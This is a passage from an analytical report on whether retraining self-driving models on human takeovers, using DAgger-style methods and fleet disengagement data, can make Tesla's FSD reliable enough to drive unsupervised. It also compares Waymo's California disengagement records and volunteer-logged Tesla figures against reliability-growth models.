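Supporters of learning from takeovers can accept Koopman's point that the list of possible situations is endless, but deny that a car must train on each one. The data-labelling company iMerit disagrees, telling Tech Brew (2026) that vehicles "must be explicitly trained" for obscure events that a human would handle without preparation. If iMerit is right, collecting miles is a very slow way to cover those events. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, says less than 1 percent of its fleet's driving data is useful. Koopman agrees that people also meet situations they have never seen, but he says they succeed through common sense, which he thinks machine learning lacks.

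Newer models weaken both that claim and Cummings's. She compared driving systems with the language models of 2023, which reasoned much less well than today's. Waymo now uses a model that combines vision and language to interpret unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside an open lane, for example, the model can prompt the car to take another route. But Waymo finds such models too slow to control a car in real time and weak at judging space on their own, so they only partly solve the problem.

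Tesla's figures, as reported by Electrek, show one major collision per 5.3 million miles with supervised FSD. They are a weaker reply because those cars had drivers ready to step in when the software's judgement fell short.

Brooks's point that people help the cars from a control room does not refute an argument about whether the cars need someone in the driver's seat. The amount of human help can also shrink. After the power cut, Waymo said it would update its cars to cross dark signals with less checking. That may mean the cars need less help, but Brooks saw a company dropping a safety check because it lacked the staff to answer. The announcement alone does not show which reading is right.

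### Karpathy's "march of nines"

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy, who left Tesla in 2022, made points that support both sides. He described progress as a "march of nines", in which each step, from 90 percent reliability to 99 percent and then to 99.9 percent, cuts the failure rate tenfold and takes the same amount of work.

This supports Tesla's side on whether the goal is reachable, but not on when. If every extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, steady work can reach any target, and there is no ceiling of the kind sceptics describe. But Karpathy estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there. Going from 500 miles between critical takeovers to 700,000 takes slightly more than three. Starting in early 2025, that would take until some time between 2030 and 2033 at the same pace. A company can go faster by putting in more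 effort each year.

Karpathy's rule of thumb is that each nine takes the same amount of work. Mobileye disputes this in *Are We on the Edge of a ChatGPT Moment for Autonomous Driving?*, which argues that each tenfold gain is harder than the last. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) say that end-to-end systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. If each nine took twice the work of the one before, the next three together would take 14 times the work of the most recent one, instead of three times. Both sides could be partly right, because if customers supply the miles, a nine may need ten times the data without ten times the effort.

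Karpathy called Tesla's strategy the more scalable one. Like Brooks, he also suspected that robotaxi companies have only moved the person out of sight, but he admitted that he did not know how Waymo's system works.

### Where the three views part

The disagreements come down to seven questions:

1. What can a takeover teach? Tesla's side expects retraining to fix the recorded failure and others like it. Lou thinks human corrections lose value as the model improves, and Koopman thinks some faults survive retraining.
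2. How fast do failure rates fall as miles accumulate? Karpathy expects equal work for each tenfold gain, and Mobileye expects the work to grow.
3. How much risk lies in situations that no car has recorded? Tesla is counting on a general model to handle them, while Koopman expects too many of them to defeat it.
4. Can simulation fill the gap? Waymo and Pony.ai train heavily in simulated traffic. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, considers real-world testing essential for finding hidden faults.
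5. How much driving would show that a car is safe with nobody at the wheel, and do the miles still count after an update?
6. What does the record of driverless fleets prove? Waymo treats it as evidence for its whole approach, but the sceptics see the joint record of cars and the people who help them.
7. Can the remote staff go too? Koopman and Brooks expect fleets to need them for years, and Tesla's argument about the driver leaves the matter open.

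## What a driving model can learn from a takeover

Tesla's argument assumes that a takeover marks a real failure, and that retraining on the log fixes that failure and others like it. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly in simulation, and found that training on takeovers improves driving models. But the human corrections in the logs are flawed training data, and how much a model improves depends on how well engineers fix those flaws.

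### Why copying good driving is not enough

Small errors can carry a model trained by imitation into positions where it has no human driving to copy, as happened with the car that edged towards the cones. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show how much this can worsen a model's performance in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

Suppose a trip consists of T decisions. As long as the car is somewhere an expert would have put it, the model departs from the expert's choice with probability ε at each decision. If every error stayed isolated, the model would make about Tε errors per trip. In the worst case, though, one error takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and every later decision is wrong too. The chance of such an error is about Tε, and on average half the trip remains when it happens, so the expected number of errors is about T²ε/2. The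 general limit, with a cost of at most 1 per decision, is:

J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected cost of the whole trip. A car that makes 10 decisions a second makes 6,000 on a ten-minute trip. At one error per million decisions, isolated errors would average 0.006 per trip, while the limit allows 36. Doubling the trip's length doubles the expected number of isolated errors but quadruples the limit.

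Some problems do show this quadratic growth. Driving is usually more forgiving, because a car that drifts slightly can steer back. But the model has to learn to do this, and good drivers provide few examples because they rarely drift far. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists this shortage among the reasons developers add post-training.

### Labelling the model's own mistakes

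Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in a loop:

1. Train a model on expert driving.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action was in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever version does best on validation data. The model now has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and the limit on its cost becomes:

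J(model) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate of the best single model on all the situations collected, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost of the trip if the expert drives from then on. If the expert needs one second to recover, u is about 10. For the ten-minute trip at the same error rate as before, uTε is 0.06. More importantly, the cost now grows in proportion to the length of the trip.

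The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The expert can label every situation the model gets into.
- The expert can recover from the model's mistakes. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the trip, u can be as large as T, and the quadratic limit returns. A driver can correct a drift in the lane but not a collision.
- Some model of the chosen type can match the expert in all the collected situations. If the expert relies on something the car's sensors miss, ε stays high however many labels the developer collects.
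- The learning method keeps closing the gap to the best single model. Ross and colleagues prove their main result for a well-behaved kind of loss function (strongly convex), which large neural networks generally lack.
- There are enough rounds. The number required grows roughly with the length of the trip, which suggests thousands for a trip of 6,000 decisions. The driving experiments described below used between one and nine.

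DAgger is a good reason to value data from the model's own mistakes, but it does not guarantee that a real car will be safe. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where mistakes hurt no one.

### From labels to takeovers

DAgger is hard to use on a road because a person has to choose steering angles while a half-trained model may be steering the car. People steer by feeling how the car responds, so their labels get worse when it does not respond to them. The model may also crash.

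Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues solved this with takeovers in *HG-DAgger* (2018). In their version, human-gated DAgger, the model drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The human then takes full control, brings the car back to safety and returns control to the model. Only the driving during these recoveries goes into the training set.

Kelly and colleagues' test road had two lanes in the same direction, with a stationary car about every 30 metres, and the model had to weave between them. The model received the car's position, heading and speed, and the distances to the lane edges and the next obstacles, but no camera images. The researchers compared three methods, each starting with the same 10,000 labels of human driving and adding about 2,000 in each of five rounds. On a real car with simulated obstacles, plain imitation led to one collision and six road departures,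 DAgger to one of each, and HG-DAgger to none. The published rates imply only about a kilometre of driving per method, and the researchers caution against reading much into the result.

Kelly and colleagues also used takeovers to learn when the model should not be trusted. They trained several networks side by side and measured how much their outputs differed, which they called doubt. They set a threshold at the average doubt during the later takeovers. In simulation, the model had 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started above the threshold as when it started below it. A driverless car needs a signal like this to decide when to stop or ask for help, but they used doubt only to assess the finished model and left using it to control the car for future work.

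DAgger works partly because its expert labels every situation the model gets into. HG-DAgger loses some of this benefit because the human labels only what happens after taking over. If the human does not notice an error, nobody corrects it. Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit tasks in which people cannot quickly spot danger and react, and driving at speed is sometimes such a task.

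### Where takeover labels go wrong

Takeovers come late because the driver has to notice the problem, decide what to do and move. At 50 km/h, the car covers 28 metres in two seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles on cars that ask the driver to take over, describes wide variation in how long drivers need to regain control. The driver of a supervised car often gets no such request. A model that copies the correction learns to brake or swerve as late as the human did.

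The seconds just before a takeover are worse training data because the car was still making its mistake. Suppose a model plans six seconds ahead and trains on six-second stretches of recorded driving. A stretch that starts two seconds before the takeover contains two seconds of the error and four of the human correcting it, so a model that copies it learns the error. Leaving out those two seconds doesn't help either, because that is when the car needed to make the right decision. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model in simulations of takeover cases, and it barely improved when the simulations began at the moment of takeover.

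Some takeovers are unnecessary, since the driver may just be impatient or want to park. Zhou and colleagues built a filter to remove these cases. A prediction model, trained on the driving system's past experience, forecasts where each nearby road user could be a moment later. If one turns up somewhere the model gave a probability below 0.01 percent, the filter treats that as the reason for the takeover. Otherwise, it discards the case. In a test that used 2,400 frames of ordinary driving as stand-ins for unnecessary takeovers, the filter correctly discarded 92.5 percent. But it checks only for unexpected behaviour by others, so it would probably also discard a takeover in which the car missed its own turn.

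Even when a takeover is justified, no one can know what would have happened without it, which is a problem for training as well as for measuring safety. An engineer who trains the model to prefer the human's path over its own is trusting the driver's judgement, and can't tell whether the car was close to crashing or the driver took over unnecessarily.

Finally, the supply of useful logs shrinks as the system improves. If one takeover were necessary every 500 miles, Tesla's current 39 million miles a day would produce 78,000 useful logs a day. At one every 700,000 miles, they would produce about 56. Kelly and colleagues saw this on a small scale when their last round produced fewer labels because the model had learned to avoid trouble.

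Drivers also pay less attention as the car improves. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* suggests that one reason may be that they come to trust a system that needs them only occasionally. If a driver misses an error and no crash follows, the error looks like good driving in the data. A falling takeover rate can therefore mean that the car has improved, that its driver has stopped watching closely, or both.

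### Repairing the corrections

In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to correct several of these defects before training. They build on the idea that takeovers provide feedback from a model's own driving on the road, and they credit that idea to a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper on human-guided continual learning by Haohan Yang and colleagues.

The data came from production cars supervised by ordinary drivers or safety testers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each log covers the 30 seconds on either side of a takeover. After removing logs with missing sensor data or broken trajectories, the team had 11,162 takeover segments, containing about four million frames. Navigation problems, such as failing to follow a right turn, were the main reason for 35.8 percent of the takeovers, and these need not involve any danger. Lane changes accounted for 33.5 percent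 and obstacle avoidance for 22.3 percent. The rest involved braking, traffic signals and other issues.

The driving model uses seven cameras and lidar. Ten times a second it proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, and the car starts to follow the one the model rates highest. For each frame, Ren and colleagues collect a set of alternatives:

- the model's 32 proposed paths
- three random variants of each, or 96 in total
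- the path the car actually took
- five copies of that path with the human correction moved earlier, by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds

A separate network, the trajectory scorer, ranks these 134 candidates. In ordinary driving and after a takeover, it learns to favour the candidate closest to the path the car took. In the six seconds before a takeover, it learns mainly to score that candidate lower relative to the alternatives. This doesn't require labelling any one alternative as right, which is sensible because nobody saw the model's plan carried out.

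The method keeps the recorded path as the training target except in the six seconds before a takeover. In those frames, it uses the best alternative path instead if that path scores more than 0.1 higher, which happened about a third of the time. Ren and colleagues then retrained only the parts of the driving model that propose and choose paths.

This reduces the harm from late and unnecessary takeovers, but not from errors that drivers miss. The method treats automated driving outside those six seconds as acceptable, so an uncorrected error stays in the training set as an example to follow.

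### One frame from log to target

The blocked lane from the start of this report shows how the method works. The numbers are invented, but the procedure is the one Ren and colleagues describe.

The car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards cones that close its lane 45 metres ahead. The driver will take over in two seconds and spend three seconds moving 3 metres to the left, into the open lane. If p(s) is the car's recorded position s seconds after this frame, moving the correction earlier by Δ seconds gives a new path:

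new path(s) = p(s + Δ) − p(Δ)

The subtraction makes the new path start where the car is now. The table shows how far left of its starting line the car would be on three of the candidates.

| Seconds from now | Metres ahead | Recorded path | Moved 1.5 s earlier | Moved 2.5 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m |
| 1 | 10 | 0 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 2 | 20 | 0 m | 1.5 m | 2.0 m |
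| 3 | 30 | 1.0 m | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 4 | 40 | 2.0 m | 3.0 m | 2.5 m |
| 5 | 50 | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | 2.5 m |

On the recorded path, the car is still half a metre short of its new position when it reaches the cones. Moving the correction 1.5 seconds earlier completes the lane change 10 metres before the cones. Moving it 2.5 seconds earlier cuts off the first half second of the driver's manoeuvre, so the car never gets all the way across.

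The method discards a shifted path if its starting speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees. The 2.5-second version passes both checks, so it is left to the scorer to reject it. Suppose the scorer gives the recorded path 0.2 and the 1.5-second version 0.9, the highest score. The 1.5-second version becomes the target because it beats the recorded path by 0.7 and the frame lies within six seconds of the takeover. Retraining moves the nearest of the model's 32 proposals closer to the target and teaches the model to choose that proposal.

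Shifting the path does not change where other road users are. If the driver waited because a van was passing on the left, an earlier lane change would have hit the van. The scorer takes the layout of the scene as input and can give such a path a low score, but the shifting step itself does not rule it out.

### What the repair achieved

Ren and colleagues set aside other takeover logs for testing. They rebuilt 596 scenes in a simulator that can generate the camera and lidar data a car would have recorded from a new position, and 587 of them gave valid results for every method. To pass, the model had to produce a valid path and avoid hitting road users, obstacles and kerbs. In the table, direct imitation means retraining on the logs as recorded. The case counts are calculated from the published percentages.

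| Type of case | Cases | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 (86.94%) | 208 (84.90%) | 227 (92.65%) |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 (61.40%) | 45 (78.95%) | 47 (82.46%) |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 (40.82%) | 19 (38.78%) | 25 (51.02%) |
| Junction | 189 | 128 (67.72%) | 140 (74.07%) | 146 (77.25%) |
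| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 (42.55%) | 30 (63.83%) | 34 (72.34%) |
| All | 587 | 416 (70.87%) | 442 (75.30%) | 479 (81.60%) |

Copying the logs removed 15 percent of the failures, and the full method removed 37 percent. So a model can learn something useful from raw takeovers, and cleaning them up more than doubles the benefit. Copying the logs made the model slightly worse at handling cut-ins and passing obstacles, perhaps because some corrections were late or unnecessary. But the differences are five cases out of 245 and one out of 49, so they could also be due to chance.

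The human corrections seem to matter, not just the scorer. When Ren and colleagues let a scorer choose only among the model's own 32 paths, success reached 73.42 percent. The size of the shift mattered too. In a separate comparison on 594 cases, success was 75.25 percent with only the half-second shift, 75.93 percent with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.48 percent with all five shifts. Nearly all the gain came from adding the 2-second and 2.5-second shifts, which suggests many drivers corrected the car about two seconds later than ideal.

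Other settings also changed the results by several percentage points. Using five random variants per path instead of three cut success to 78.62 percent. Ren and colleagues compared settings on the same scenes that produced their main result, so some of the advantage may come from tuning to those scenes. They also tried training the scorer on pairs in which the human's path always counted as better than the model's. This version succeeded 76.31 percent of the time, compared with 81.39 percent for their method on the same cases, which suggests that drivers' corrections are not reliable enough to treat as right every time.

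All these scenes came from takeovers, yet the deployed model passed 71 percent of them in simulation without help. If the simulation is accurate, most of these takeovers did not prevent a collision, which fits the earlier argument that Elluswamy's test for removing the driver is cautious. But the automated checks do not cover everything a driver might object to, such as a missed turn. The scenes are also a selected set of difficult ones, so the share may differ for takeovers in general.

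The experiment has three further limits. It covers a single round of training, and the improved model did not go back on the road to collect new takeovers. The surrounding traffic repeats its recorded movements whatever the car does, so an oncoming driver may not brake when a real one would, or may slow down for a manoeuvre the car no longer makes. And because the test scenes all come from takeovers, the results do not show whether retraining made ordinary driving worse, or whether it helps in situations the fleet has never encountered.

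### What more rounds add

Two groups have tested repeated rounds in CARLA, a driving simulator. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) and *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human supervisor with a program that reads the exact position of everything from the simulator. The program has no lapses in attention and applies the same standards throughout, so the results are probably better than human supervisors would produce. Both groups tested their models on the same 220 difficult routes.

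In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the program takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs sharply from the model's. The model first learns to copy the corrections, then to prefer the program's action over its own. In a comparison after limited training, copying alone raised the share of routes completed without a violation from 25.35 to 29.82 percent, and both steps together raised it to 34.88 percent. Further rounds raised it to 40.83 percent, but it stopped improving after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model, which can detect a traffic light but cannot tell whether it is red or green.

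Gao and colleagues used a stronger model that writes a short statement of what it is about to do, and why, before it drives. This let them use the second before a takeover, when there is no correct driving to copy, by labelling it with a warning such as "Stop now to avoid a collision". After three rounds, the success rate had risen from 64.84 to 73.73 percent. The average time to collision, a measure of how much room the car leaves, rose by 11.76 percent, almost all of it in the first round. Gao and colleagues suspect the gains were limited because the supervising program has information that the model's single front camera cannot capture. If so, DAgger's assumption that the model can match the expert fails, and no number of takeovers can make up for that. A human supervisor has less of an information advantage over a car with good cameras, so a real fleet might improve for longer.

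Gao and colleagues also varied how much takeover data they mixed with ordinary driving data. The model did best when takeovers made up 20 percent of the mix and worst when it trained on takeover data alone. Developers therefore cannot discard the ordinary driving data, because the model needs it to keep its basic skills.

Zhou and colleagues give the best evidence that fixing one failure helps with others like it. They analysed 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a vehicle cutting in. After training on fewer than 5 percent of the cases, in simulations built around the moment when the other road user first did something unexpected, their model passed 82 percent of the pedestrian and cyclist tests and 81 percent of the cut-in tests. A model trained on plain replays of the logs passed 55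 and 58 percent. When the researchers picked the starting moment at random, the pass rates were about 50 percent, and the car often got stuck because it had become too cautious.

| Experiment | Who took over | Training rounds | Success in the comparison | Success with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Drivers and safety testers | 1 | 70.87% (deployed model) | 81.60% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Robotaxi drivers | 1 | 55% and 58% (replayed logs) | 82% and 81% |
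| Liu and colleagues | Program | 5, levelling off after the 4th | 25.35% (before takeover training) | 40.83% |
| Gao and colleagues | Program | 3 | 64.84% (before takeover training) | 73.73% |

The success rates can't be compared between rows that used different tests, but the direction of the results is consistent. Research on city buses had a similar result. *DTCCL* (2025) describes a system that responds to each disengagement by generating safe and unsafe variations of the scene, with the surrounding traffic in slightly different positions. Its planning score was 48.6 percent better than with direct retraining.

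There is less evidence on whether the lessons carry over to new kinds of situation. Liu and colleagues tried their model on a separate set of tests with hidden hazards that it had not trained on, and its average driving score rose from 68.17 to 76.67. That is encouraging, but the tests present common problems in an unfamiliar form: parked cars, sudden braking, left turns and red lights. None of these experiments left a whole kind of situation out of the training data and then tested the model on it.

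Lou's objection was that human guidance loses its value once the model drives better than the human. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a case in which the model surpassed the human expert. When another vehicle cut in from the side, the expert usually stopped abruptly. Over nine cycles of driving and retraining, the model gradually learned to steer behind the vehicle, with less unnecessary stopping. So learning from takeovers need not limit the model to what the human did, provided that training involves more than copying. A takeover can also simply mark a situation worth practising, which is how World Engine, a system that generates dangerous scenes from fleet logs, uses takeovers.

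## How failure rates have changed with miles driven

In the experiment on Chinese production cars, one round of retraining on takeovers removed 37 percent of the failures in the test scenes. To meet Elluswamy's test for removing the driver, a developer would have to go from 500 miles between critical takeovers to 700,000, which means removing 99.93 percent of them. If every round removed 37 percent of the remaining failures, 16 rounds would be enough. But in the simulator experiments the gains shrank after the first few rounds, so a developer needs some way to predict how fast failures fall as miles driven increase.

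### The reliability-growth law

Engineers studied this problem long before self-driving cars. In 1964 J. T. Duane of General Electric plotted the failure rates of aircraft equipment against total operating hours, with both on logarithmic scales, and got nearly straight lines. In the 1970s Larry Crow, at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned the pattern into a statistical model that engineers call Crow-AMSAA. Applied to driving, the expected number of failures in the first D miles is:

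N(D) = λ · D^(1 − α)

Here λ sets the scale, and α, the growth exponent, lies between 0 and 1. The slope of this curve is the current failure rate, and its inverse is the current number of miles between failures:

M(D) = D^α / (λ · (1 − α))

The exponent α measures how quickly the product improves as it is driven more miles. If α is 0, it never improves. If α is 0.5, driving four times as far doubles the miles between failures, and each additional one of Karpathy's "nines" requires 100 times as many total miles. As α approaches 1, doubling the miles driven nearly doubles the miles between failures. The formula doesn't work when α is exactly 1, but assuming that miles between failures grow in direct proportion to miles driven still gives a useful best case.

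Multiplying the miles between failures by k takes k^(1/α) times as many total miles. The table applies this to a 1,400-fold increase, from 500 miles between failures to 700,000. The exponents are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a driving system. The last column starts from the 3 billion miles Tesla's fleet had driven by early 2025, when the 500-mile figure was current.

| Exponent | Growth in miles needed | Total miles needed |
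|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400-fold | 4.2 trillion |
| 0.6 | 175,000-fold | 530 trillion |
| 0.4 | 73 million-fold | 220,000 trillion |

Even the smallest total is more than all Americans drive in a year, and Tesla's fleet would need almost 300 years to cover it at its current pace. So if the failure rate only fell in proportion to miles driven, Tesla could not reach the target just by collecting more miles. It would also have to learn more from each mile, for example with a larger network or better data selection, or show that a lower target is safe enough.

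### Waymo's record in California

California has the longest public record of disengagements. From 2014 the state required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safety required switching the system off, which is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.

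Waymo's *Accelerating the pace of learning* reports that the company's rate fell from 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2015 to 0.2 in 2016. Disengagements dropped from 341 to 124, although the cars drove 50 percent further. The table converts these rates to miles per disengagement and adds figures for later years from Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021), Hetzner, and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

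| Reporting year | Waymo's miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | about 1,250 |
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2020 | 29,945 |
| 2023 | 17,311 |
| 2025 | 19,234 |

Waymo improved too quickly between 2015 and 2016 for the growth law to explain. Its total mileage across the two California reports grew about 2.5-fold while miles per disengagement grew fourfold, which gives an exponent of about 1.5. Counting the miles it drove before the reports began would raise the exponent. Something besides accumulated miles must have helped. Waymo credited better software and hardware, and said its engineers turned each disengagement into hundreds or thousands of simulated variations.

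After 2020 the trend reversed, and the 2025 figure is still 36 percent below the peak. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), explains that companies need not report disengagements of cars in commercial deployment. As Waymo's driverless service grew, much of its routine driving therefore left the sample. In early 2026 its fleet drove more miles in a week than the 3.35 million test miles it reported for all of 2025. The remaining test miles may have been harder, so the reversal does not show that Waymo's cars got worse.

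Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times Waymo's figure. But Zoox reported only 20 disengagements, so its true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. The average for Nuro, which supplies driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, fell from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, which opposes a ballot measure backed by Uber, presents this as evidence that the technology is unproven. That may be right, but moving tests to harder streets would also lower a company's average. The California DMV says the reports are not designed for such comparisons, and Robohub points out that different teams report different things.

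### Why California stopped asking

California has dropped its requirement to report disengagements, so the 2025 figures may be the last of their kind. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* argues that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The old rule's wording was narrower than that, but companies had to interpret the rule themselves, and a cautious company could look worse than a careless one.

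A California DMV guide to the new rules lists four reports for tests with a driver, covering collisions, hard braking, miles driven and system failures. The version the DMV proposed in February 2026 counted hard braking when a car lost at least 3 metres per second of speed while slowing at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Unlike a takeover, a hard-braking event does not depend on a driver's judgement.

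The new system-failure report covers takeovers only when a malfunction or degradation stops the system from driving reliably. If the driving model plans a bad left turn and the test driver steps in, but all the sensors and computers are working, a company could reasonably decide that nothing malfunctioned and leave the event out. The new data may therefore be better for regulating cars but worse for judging whether their driving models learn from takeovers.

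### What volunteers record about Tesla

Tesla's supervised cars never appeared in the California reports, which exclude systems below Level 3, and Tesla has not published its takeover rates. Fred Lambert notes in Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don’t do anything, give us the data* that Tesla's 2024 updates gave improvements as multiples, such as "4x", without the underlying figures.

The main substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, a website where volunteer owners log their drives. According to Fortune, they record problems on the car's screen during the trip, and the site recognises its top contributors each week. The tracker counts a disengagement as critical if the driver had to keep the car from crashing, running a red light or stop sign, driving on the wrong side of the road or doing something else unsafe. It counts a wrong lane or a badly handled merge as non-critical.

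In early 2025, Electrek calculated 183 miles per critical takeover for version 12.5 and 489 for version 13, a 2.7-fold improvement. This was about half the five- to sixfold gain Tesla had promised. The highway figure Musk had praised fell from 723 to 624 miles after volunteers had logged roughly twice as much driving.

The figures then got worse. Version 13.2.9 averaged 342 miles between critical takeovers over 40,000 miles of driving, while the other 13.2 versions averaged more than 500 over some 50,000 miles. Each group had about 100 critical takeovers, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. According to Electrek, Tesla's own crash data also worsened in 2025. But the two groups of trips may have differed in roads, weather and drivers, so the software may not have caused the decline.

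Reported disengagement rates depend partly on who records them. The professional testing firm AMCI drove more than 1,000 miles on version 12.5 and stepped in over 75 times, or once every 13 miles, according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions*. Volunteers using version 12.5.1 reported a disengagement of any kind every 31 miles and a critical one every 174. AMCI may have counted smaller corrections, and its route included mountain roads and rural highways as well as city streets, as Government Technology's *How often does Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ require human intervention?* reports. Either way, a developer could more than double its published miles between disengagements by changing who drives and what they record.

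Location matters even more. In the tracker's data up to June 2026, Texas averaged 2,524 miles per critical takeover, while California averaged 345. If a few busy contributors moved from one state to the other, the national average could change without any change in the software.

### Version 14

The latest detailed figures come from *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog analysis of the volunteers' data up to June 2026. The percentages below cover volunteers with at least 50 logged miles. Some averages differ from Electrek's because the tracker had collected more data by then.

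| Version | Miles per critical takeover | City figure | Drives with a critical takeover | Drives with any disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 273 | 129 | 6.8% | 26.0% |
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

The city figures are far above the 21 and 40 miles that Hetzner gave for versions 12.5 and 13. His figures look more like they count all disengagements. Growth between the two versions is similar in both sources, at 1.9-fold in Hetzner's figures and 1.7-fold in the city figures.

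Version 14.1 is an outlier, at 9,263 miles. According to the blog, this is because the sample was small. A few early users had unusually clean drives, and the average settled once more people joined. Its evidence is that the share of drives without a critical takeover barely changed between 14.1 and 14.2, falling from 99.8 to 98.9 percent. But the share of drives with one rose from 0.2 to 1.1 percent, more than fivefold, as the fall in miles would lead us to expect.

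Earlier data also make the small-sample explanation doubtful. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles per critical takeover over version 14's first 4,000 miles, which implies five or six takeovers. Version 14.1 would have needed more than 40,000 further miles without another to finish at 9,263 miles per critical takeover. It may have done so, or someone may have later reclassified or removed the early entries.

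The choice of volunteers has a large effect too. Including people with under 50 miles triples version 14.1's share of drives with a critical takeover, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, though the blog calls such differences negligible because they are at most half a percentage point. Tesla then released version 14.2 with a free trial to about 1.5 million cars, so the mix of drivers probably changed again.

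Comparing 13.2 with 14.2 and 14.3, and leaving out 14.1, is more reliable. Miles per critical takeover then rose nearly fourfold, less than the five- to eightfold gain the blog claims. In version 14.3, critical takeovers stayed about as rare as before, but the share of drives with any disengagement doubled, so one measure is not enough. The blog attributes the increase to release 14.3.2, in which phantom braking and navigation errors returned.

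Tesla has since updated the software, and by late August 2026 the latest version was 14.3.7. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account of that version failing to stop at an active railway crossing. One such failure is little evidence about the rate, but a count of critical takeovers should include events like it.

### What the Tesla record implies

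These figures allow a rough estimate of the growth exponent. Between early 2025 and May 2026, miles per critical takeover rose from 489 to about 1,750, or 3.6-fold, while the fleet's total mileage rose from 3 billion to 10 billion, or 3.3-fold. That gives an exponent of about 1. The exponent is much lower over a longer period. The blog's projection starts at 128 miles per critical takeover, which it dates to the start of 2022, when the fleet had driven roughly 6 million miles. Since then, miles per critical takeover have grown 14-fold and total miles about 1,700-fold, for an exponent of about 0.35.

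The exponent changes from 0.35 to 1 depending on the starting date, so it is a poor basis for a forecast. The change suggests that the reported failure rates depended on changes in the software and in who was reporting, as well as on the number of miles driven. Tesla's supporters can still fairly say that the recent figure describes today's software better.

Electrek considers 10,000 miles per critical takeover roughly enough for unsupervised driving in limited areas. That is 5.7 times the version 14.3 figure. With an exponent of 1, the fleet would reach that level after a total of 57 billion miles, in about 2029 at its current pace. With an exponent of 0.6 it would need about 180 billion miles, and with 0.4 about 780 billion.

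*The Tracker Shows a Collapse* extrapolates by date instead of mileage. In its fit, Tesla's miles per critical takeover double roughly every year and reach a threshold of 48,000 around 2031. The blog derives that threshold from its estimate that Waymo drove about 30,000 city miles between disengagements when it removed its safety drivers. At the same pace, Tesla would pass 700,000 miles per critical takeover around 2034.

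The fit has two problems that bias it in opposite directions. It places version 13.2.9 in mid-2024, but Fortune reports that Tesla released it in May 2025, so the fit understates the speed of recent progress. On the other hand, the last data point, 1,950 miles, has about half the weight, and it is an average for all of version 14 that includes the doubtful 14.1 results. The blog's own estimate of the uncertainty by 2032 is about two orders of magnitude.

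### What more training data does to a driving model

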